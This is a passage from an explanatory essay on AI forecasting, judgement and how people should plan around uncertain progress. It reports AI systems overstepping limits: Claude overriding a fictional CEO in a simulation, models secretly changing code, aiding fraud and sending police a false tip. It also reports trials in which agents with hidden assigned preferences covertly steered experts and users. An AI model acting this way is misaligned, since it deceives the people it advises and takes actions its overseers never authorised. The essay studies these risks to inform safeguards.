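A third argument is that more tasks will become checkable. Feedback on strategy is scarce and noisy, but parts of a decision may be checkable even if the whole isn't, and training on those parts could make plans much better without improving the model's judgement. In the earlier example of a five-part plan, a model had an 80% chance of getting each part right, so about 33% of its plans were right throughout. If training on checkable answers raised the chance to 99% for four of the parts, and the fifth,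 which needs judgement, stayed at 80%, about 77% of plans would be right throughout (0.99⁴ × 0.8).

They would then stop improving, because the fifth part limits the share to 80%. A developer who saw the rise from 33% to 77% might wrongly expect it to continue. Forecasting may be at an earlier stage of the same pattern. In October 2025, models without access to market prices were improving on ForecastBench's market questions by 0.036 a year, more than twice the rate of the leading models that could see the prices. But a model that starts far behind the market can improve quickly by finding information that traders already have. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* reports that the information models add to the price stayed near zero from 2024 to 2026 and didn't increase with scale.

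### Limits of the task

A forecaster's scores may stop improving because the task limits every forecaster, human or machine, or because the model has limits that a different system could overcome. These are easy to confuse, but if anyone does better on the same questions with the same information, the limit is not in the task. Superforecasters added information to market prices in the one round with human forecasts, which suggests that the models' failure to do so is not a limit of the task.

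Chance sets the clearest limit on the task. Suppose a forecaster knows that each of many events has exactly a 70% chance of happening, and says so. By the earlier formula for an honest forecast, q(1 − q), her expected Brier score is

0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21

No forecaster can do better with that information. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, which is 0.04 worse than the best possible score. A model and a person could therefore differ a good deal in skill and have almost the same score.

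This also means that the straight-line trend on ForecastBench has to flatten. At 0.016 a year, scores would fall from 0.101 in October 2025 to a perfect zero in early 2032, which would require a model to foresee every event with certainty. Nobody knows where the trend will flatten, because nobody knows the true probabilities of the events.

The limit can move, however, because a probability of 70% usually reflects gaps in the forecaster's knowledge as well as chance. If half of the 70% events actually have a 95% chance and the other half a 45% chance, a system with enough evidence to distinguish them can get a better score. Its expected score is the average of 0.95 × 0.05 and 0.45 × 0.55, which is about 0.15 instead of 0.21. For example, the owner of the bakery may think there is a 70% chance that her landlord will renew the lease, while someone who has seen the landlord's application to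 turn the building into flats is almost certain that the lease won't be renewed. A system that reads every planning application will have a lower limit than the owner does. It will have no such advantage on a question where everyone has the same evidence and the rest is luck.

More skilled forecasters may also be able to predict further ahead. The Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days away. AI systems might therefore keep improving on distant questions after they stop improving on questions about the next month. Hardly anyone has tested this, because the distant questions haven't resolved yet.

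In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did. They think that chance limits performance in some fields and that trained people are already close to that limit. They therefore predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform" trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. The prediction applies most strongly to teams of people, especially teams with simple automated tools, according to conditions quoted in a reader's comment on their newsletter, AI Snake Oil.

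A 2026 reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, describes their predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already falsified or soon to be. It is too early to call the forecasting prediction falsified. The best evidence, the comparison between the Pros and the bots, shows the two teams almost level. A bot won the Metaculus Cup, but it competed against individuals on about fifty questions, many of them not geopolitical. To refute the prediction, AI systems would have to beat a good team by a clear margin on geopolitical questions, probably over several seasons.

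The results make the prediction look less safe than it did in April 2025, when the Pros were well ahead. If people had been at the limit all along, bots should catch up with them and then stop improving. The last two seasons fit that pattern, but they would look the same if bots were about to pull ahead. The clause about tools also needs a firmer definition, because a human team that can use an AI forecaster could copy its answer and would rarely lose to one by much. The prediction would then be almost impossible to refute.

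### Limits of the model

Other sceptics think language models lack something that good judgement requires. Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg argued in *Theory Is All You Need* (2024) that AI makes predictions from past data, whereas people can form a theory that the data don't yet support and then act to test it. Their main example is powered flight. Around 1900, the record of failed machines and the opinion of many experts suggested it wouldn't work. The Wright brothers had a theory about what was missing, broke the problem into parts such as lift and steering, and did experiments that produced the evidence. A system that faithfully summarised everything written at the time might have advised them not to try.

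The bakery owner may be in a similar position if she believes people in her town would subscribe to a daily loaf, although no bakery there has tried it. A base rate won't help her much. We can easily exaggerate this point, though, because we remember the Wright brothers and forget the many inventors whose theories also contradicted the evidence and were wrong. A model that sticks to the evidence will usually be right about such people. It will miss the rare exceptions, which may matter more than all the rest if one success makes up for a hundred failures.

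Results from 2026 support this argument in some ways and weaken it in others. The model that Kirgis and colleagues set to do research gave up its most ambitious idea after a small test, which is almost the opposite of what the Wright brothers did. But some training methods that AI systems proposed worked when researchers tested them. *Tetlock Among the Machines* describes an earlier doubt that models could produce insights near the edge of human knowledge, which ended when they began to solve important open problems in mathematics. However, a proof can be checked, so a system can try many wild ideas and keep the one that works. A person putting their life savings into a single idea for a shop can't do that. The evidence suggests that models can form new theories, but it doesn't show whether they can tell which unproven theory deserves years of commitment.

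Another possible limit is tacit knowledge, the unwritten experience behind much human judgement. An experienced baker can sense from a short conversation whether a new assistant will still be there in six months. If forecasting depended heavily on such knowledge, AI systems should have stayed well behind human forecasters on one-off events. But Cassi's system caught up with superforecasters on the market questions, many of which are about such events. Journalists write about most of these events, so the result is little evidence about cases like the assistant's. Models also lack some knowledge only because nobody has given it to them. A model with the bakery's staff records could work out how long previous assistants stayed, though it would still lack what the baker learned from talking to the new one.

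The broadest doubt is about the design of language models. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, has argued for years that systems trained mainly to predict text will not reach human-level intelligence. He thinks text captures only a small part of the world, and that a system needs an internal model of the world, learned largely from video and other observations, so that it can predict the effects of its actions and plan.

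Some recent failures look like what LeCun would expect. Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than it would have by always answering 50% when forecasting the effects of a change of government in Freeciv, and Kimi K3 kept ordering stock that wasn't selling in the vending machine simulation. But one language model's failure doesn't show that the design caused it. GPT-6.1 Sol is also a language model, and it managed the same vending machines better than the conventional program did. A stronger test would be a task on which successive language models kept failing while a system of the kind LeCun wants succeeded. None of the tests of judgement so far makes that comparison.

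His claim is also about human-level intelligence as a whole, and a system can fall short of that and still forecast as well as the best people. If he is right, language models may stop improving at planning long before they match a good manager, and further progress will require a different kind of system. That would matter a lot to a company that had invested heavily in language models, but the bakery owner could switch to whichever system gave her better advice.

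## How should people plan while they do not know whether it will grow?

People who use language models have to decide which tasks to hand over now and how to prepare for models that may or may not keep improving. The first decision depends on how today's models compare with the alternatives. Forecasts of progress matter for choices whose effects last for years, such as training staff or signing long contracts. People who confuse the two decisions may trust a mediocre AI adviser today because they expect brilliant ones by 2030, or fail to prepare for better models because today's have disappointed them.

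### What a mistake costs

Suppose the bakery owner often gets requests for large catering orders, and loses money when she accepts a bad one or refuses a good one. If e is the chance of a wrong choice, L the average loss from one and c the cost of making the decision, her expected loss per request is

e × L + c

When she decides alone, she is wrong 15% of the time and uses £40 worth of her time. A model is wrong 10% of the time and costs £1. She could also spend £20 worth of time checking the model's answer. A careful check corrects half of the model's errors but leads her to overrule 2% of its right answers, so the final error rate is

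0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 6.8%

A careless check corrects only a fifth of the errors and overrules just as many right answers, which leaves an error rate of 9.8%. These are the expected losses:

| Loss from a wrong choice | Owner alone | Model alone | Model, careful check | Model, careless check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| £100 | £55 | £11 | £28 | £31 |
| £1,000 | £190 | £101 | £89 | £119 |
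| £20,000 | £3,040 | £2,001 | £1,381 | £1,981 |

On small orders, checking costs more than it saves. The careful check saves money overall once a wrong choice costs more than £625, but the careless check does so only once a wrong choice costs more than £10,000.

These error rates are invented, and for most open decisions nobody knows the real ones. The owner can still work out how bad the model would have to be before she should decide alone. It would have to be wrong about 19% of the time with £1,000 at stake, but only just over 15% with £20,000 at stake. The second figure is almost the same as her own error rate, because the time she saves hardly matters when the stakes are that high. She can therefore delegate small decisions on a rough estimate of the model's accuracy, but needs a better estimate for large ones. Testing the model on her own past orders would help. Nesta, a British innovation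 charity, tested Claude on the kind of work Nesta does, to find out whether the model was reliable as an analyst as well as a programmer (*Three tips we learnt from benchmarking Claude as a quant analyst*).

The benefit also depends on who receives the advice. Kim, in *AI can boost your business — or quietly make it worse*, describes an experiment in Kenya in which researchers gave half of a group of small-business owners a chatbot based on GPT-4. On average, it made no significant difference to sales or profits. Businesses that had been doing well improved by more than 15%, while those that had been doing badly got worse by roughly 10%. The stronger and weaker owners asked similar questions and got similar advice, but the stronger owners picked out the suggestions that suited their business. So an error rate that one user measures may be wrong for another user of the same model.

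Checking seems to work best when the right answer is clear. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) found that security analysts working with an AI agent judged suspicious emails 77% more accurately than analysts without one. Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the agent, but whether an email is an attack is a matter of fact. Combining people and AI can also make results worse, as it did in the Kickstarter tournament. In an online trial of beauty adverts that Fortune (2025) describes, adverts made entirely by AI did best, and those made by people and then edited by AI did less well.

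Checking takes the reviewer's time and can also leave the AI waiting. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that AI agents at Anthropic spend around 80% of their session time waiting for people. Fewer, better-placed checks may reduce the waiting. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy cites research by John Horton and Peyman Shahidi, who found it most efficient to group tasks together and have people contribute at the start and end.

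### Fifty analysts and a coin toss

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption about experts working with AI agents, which is that the agent writes the code and does the calculations while the expert decides what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reported a randomised trial that tested whether experts make those decisions.

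The participants were 50 specialists in causal inference, which means using data to work out what caused what. Each worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running Claude Opus 4.8. They had to estimate how much a subsidised advisory service had helped farms in a fictional cooperative, and recommend either extending it to all farms or ending it. The cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3–4%.

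The analysis required four choices, each between two defensible options. A coin toss decided which option the agent would favour. Hidden instructions told it to make the best honest case for that option, without distorting the data, and to give way if the evidence clearly pointed the other way. The participants didn't know about the coin toss. The Ukrainian news site OBOZ.UA gives the results for each choice:

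| Choice | Options | Followed the agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weight of each farm | By production, or equal | 90% |
| Method of comparison | Adjusted levels, or changes over time | 82% |
| Farms covered | All members, or only those enrolled | 81% |

On average, participants chose the side the agent argued for 86% of the time, against the 50% expected if it had no influence. That is equivalent to the agent deciding 72% of the choices and people making the other 28% alone, agreeing with it half the time by chance. Participants who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent argued for the other one, but only 6% of the time when it agreed with them. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence,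 though a study of 50 people could easily miss a moderate effect.

The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured extending the service, 54% of participants recommended doing so, compared with 36% when it favoured ending it. The effect was not statistically significant in the main analysis (p = 0.069), and TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* points out that the test was one-sided, which makes significance easier to reach. But the four earlier choices had already shaped the numbers behind people's recommendations. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations from the agents' assigned preferences alone, compared with 61% by always guessing the more common recommendation.

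When participants explained their choices afterwards, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. An organisation that asks its staff how much they relied on AI may therefore get sincere but misleading answers.

### What the trial means for human checking

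The trial doesn't show that the analysts made bad decisions, because both options were always defensible. Someone who hears a good argument for one of two reasonable methods may sensibly adopt that method. The researchers also deliberately strengthened the agent's preferences, and they tested only one task, one profession and one model. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) adds that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, which makes it a weaker safeguard than one registered at the outset.

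The agent may even have improved the work. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that three of the 50 analysts who used it made serious errors in method, as did six of another 11 who chose to work without an agent. The median time was 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without. Those 11 had less experience on average, so the agent may not have caused either difference.

The trial does undermine the idea that a person's approval is an independent second opinion. A reviewer might catch a coding error and still adopt the agent's view of what to measure. For choices like this, a planner should expect review to be closer to the careless check in the table unless there is evidence that it is better. The film experiments suggest a similar problem with questions of fact, since people with AI answers almost stopped saying "I don't know".

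In a separate experiment, Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues gave 233 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker or responding to criticism at work, with one option designed to be the best. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that AI advisers with a hidden aim of promoting a worse option raised the odds that people preferred that option roughly five- to eightfold. Between 76% and 87% of people still called those advisers helpful. The participants weren't professionals checking their own work, but the result makes it harder to dismiss the other trial on the grounds that its options were equally good.

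The risk grows when many organisations use the same model. Suppose five teams each face a choice between two reasonable methods. If each team independently has an even chance of picking either, all five will agree about 6% of the time. If they all use a model that leads each team to pick the same method 86% of the time, all five will pick that method about 47% of the time. A government that commissioned five reports might mistake their agreement for strong evidence.

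Models can develop preferences without anyone assigning them. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) found that some agents analysed identical numbers differently when the researchers changed what the numbers were said to measure. A search for mistakes may not reveal this, because two sound analyses can reach different conclusions. In *Inference after coding agents* (2026), two leading models judged up to 99.5% of the agents' analyses methodologically sound, though this relies on AI models to review AI work.

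Mediafax lists some remedies, including having the agent present the case for both options and asking the expert's opinion first. The trial suggests that asking first would help only partly, since people who had already taken the opposite side still switched more often than not. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, recommends instructing the agent to state each such choice and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. One could also test whether the choices affect the result. Four choices with two options each give only 16 versions of the analysis, and an agent can run them all. If every version puts the gain above the board's threshold, nobody needs to settle which method is best. If only half do, the board should know that before it decides.

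### Good judgement and obedience

Better judgement would not guarantee that a model stays within its instructions. Suppose the bakery owner tells an agent never to buy from a certain supplier. The agent correctly works out that the supplier now offers the best flour at the best price, and places an order it has no authority to place. The owner may also have a reason she never mentioned, such as a family quarrel.

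The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) describes a simulation in which Claude overrode a decision by a fictional version of Anthropic's chief executive. Claude may have acted ethically, but Aengus Lynch, the lead researcher, called the override "clearly an example of AI out of control". In other case studies by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), models secretly changed code and helped users commit fraud. These situations were artificial, so they show what models can do rather than how often they do it. Models have also taken unplanned actions outside simulations. According to The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*, Anthropic disclosed that during an internal test Claude had sent the police a false tip about an unsolved murder.

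A low error rate on catering orders therefore doesn't justify giving an agent the bakery's bank details. The owner can limit the damage by letting the agent recommend orders but not place them, or by capping what it can spend. These limits work whether the agent makes a mistake or disobeys instructions, provided it can't get around them.

### Keeping an alternative

The second decision is what to prepare for. Suppose a consulting firm is thinking of ending its graduate training because it expects models to take over the work. Continuing the training costs £2 million. If models fail to improve, having trained people will save the firm £10 million, and if models do improve, it will save nothing. The firm gives improvement a 70% chance. On average, the training is still worth

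0.3 × £10 million = £3 million

which is £1 million more than it costs. The firm should end the training only if it thinks the chance of improvement is above 80%. It can consistently believe that models will probably improve and still pay for the possibility that they won't, just as people insure houses that will probably never burn down.

The result depends on the saving as much as on the probability. If trained people would save only £6 million, the training would be worth £1.8 million and the firm should end it. But the example assumes that trained people would save nothing if models improved. The firm might still need them to check the models' advice or explain it to clients. If that work saved £1 million, the training in the original example would be worth £3.7 million.

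A firm deciding whether to train juniors may also ignore the benefits to others. Today's juniors become the experts of the 2030s, but a firm that trains them may lose them to a competitor. Each firm can therefore gain by cutting its training while the profession loses. Business Today reports that Anthropic's junior technical hiring has fallen from 27% to 9%, presumably as a share of its technical hires. One company's hiring is weak evidence about the whole labour market, but the same trend elsewhere would leave fewer people able to take over if models stopped improving.

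People can use the models and still preserve their own expertise. The bakery owner could decide one catering request in ten before looking at the model's answer, which would keep her in practice and show her how her judgement compares with the model's. She could also record each decision, her reasons for it and what she expected to happen, which would take little time. These records would help her improve her own judgement if models stop improving, and test new models if they continue to improve.

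### Small steps and better tests

Now suppose the owner could let an AI agent run her ordering and staffing for a year. She would gain £10,000 if the agent is good enough and lose £15,000 if it isn't, and she thinks there is a 70% chance that it is. If she switches straight away, she gains £2,500 on average (0.7 × £10,000 − 0.3 × £15,000). If she could first run a perfect test of the agent, she would switch only if it passed, and would gain £7,000 on average (0.7 × £10,000). The test is therefore worth up to £4,500 to her (£7,000 − £2,500).

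Real tests are less reliable. If a test gives the right verdict 80% of the time, whether the agent is good or bad, and she switches only when the agent passes, she gains

0.7 × 0.8 × £10,000 − 0.3 × 0.2 × £15,000 = £4,700

so this test is worth up to £2,200. A test that is right only 60% of the time is worth nothing. Even after the agent failed it, the chance that the agent was good would be about 61%, and switching would still be very slightly profitable on average. She would switch whatever the result, so she would have no reason to pay for the test. Many tests of judgement have used too few cases to change a decision like this one, and adding cases could make them far more valuable to the people relying on them.

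She can also risk less, for instance by letting the agent order only drinks for the first month. Kim describes a farmer in China who had come to trust an AI's advice on planting and fertiliser. He sprayed a herbicide it recommended across acres of sesame, and by the next day much of the crop had withered. He could have sprayed a single row first and waited a day to see the result.

The farmer's good record also does not rule out rare disasters. If one tip in 50 is disastrous, there is a 55% chance of getting 30 good tips in a row. To be reasonably sure that disasters occur less than once in 100 tips, he would need about 300 tips without one. Where a single mistake could ruin someone, running a small trial or strictly limiting what the model can do is safer than relying on a run of successes.

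It helps to set thresholds before the results arrive, because afterwards the owner could too easily excuse a bad month or stop testing after a good one. She might decide to let the model handle orders of up to £1,000 once it has made fewer than 15 mistakes in 100, and to take over again if it later makes more than 20. A result should count only for the model that was tested. In the battery simulation, several newer models did worse than older ones, so an upgrade is a reason to test again.

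### Building better advisers, or waiting for them

Governments and charities must also decide whether to invest in AI that helps people reason, before they know how good it will become. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) argues for speeding up this kind of AI relative to other kinds. ("Epistemics" here means how people and societies form their beliefs.) Technology usually provides clearer feedback than forecasting or policy, so developers may get much better at building powerful things than at foreseeing their effects. The author also expects early choices to last. People may be more willing to support a method for finding the truth before they learn that it contradicts their views.

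The essay advises against work that greater computing power or commercial demand will make unnecessary. It favours experiments on which kinds of argument help people reach the truth on questions that are hard to verify. It also favours better tests, which encourage developers to improve their models and show governments what AI can do. Finally, it calls for research on when people should trust AI. The Anthropic trial strengthens the case for this research, because better AI advice does little for human oversight if people can't tell when the AI has made their decision for them.

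Gooen is also enthusiastic. He thinks that people who could forecast much better would make few foreseeable mistakes, and would try more unusual projects because they could reject the bad ones sooner. But he is unsure how much the scaffold matters compared with the model inside it. If models improve much faster than scaffolds, the large AI companies may do all the useful work, and he thinks that if outside projects fail, it will most likely be by having no effect. He also suggests that developers use their forecasting tools to judge whether further progress would do harm. This safeguard depends on how well the tools answer a long-range causal question, which is the kind that researchers have tested least.

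A reader objected that going from analysis to effective decisions is a big leap. A model might answer well-posed questions accurately but fail to think of the right options, predict what each would lead to, or get anyone to use the answer. The reader imagined a government that had failed for two decades to get another country to sign an agreement, and a forecast that gave it a 10% chance of succeeding within a year. A new ambassador then got the agreement signed by meeting every member of the other country's parliament, which nobody had tried. The 10% may have been a good forecast given the strategies people knew about, but the ambassador succeeded by finding a new one.

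Gooen replied that people also struggle with conditional questions and that he expected AI to do at least about as well. He accepted that some kinds of human invention would be hard to beat for a while. The reader proposed mixing options from models and people and seeing whose did better. EuroExec came fairly close to this test, and the experts won, but nobody carried out the plans.

The case for waiting is that progress keeps making specialised tools obsolete and more evidence will arrive. A small business loses little by buying an AI adviser next year rather than now. Waiting is riskier when preparation takes a long time, because a firm that can buy a better model in an afternoon still can't quickly train an expert or reconstruct ten years of unrecorded decisions.

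According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, progress in AI could plausibly slow or level off by 2030, continue at about its current rate, or accelerate sharply if AI systems speed up AI research. These scenarios cover AI's abilities in general, and judgement could lag behind the rest in any of them. The report also describes a dilemma for governments, which may adopt ineffective measures if they act before the evidence is in, but may be unprepared if they wait for it. A rule that takes effect only when models pass a stated test, and expires unless the government renews it, would ease that dilemma, but it would require a trustworthy test of judgement.
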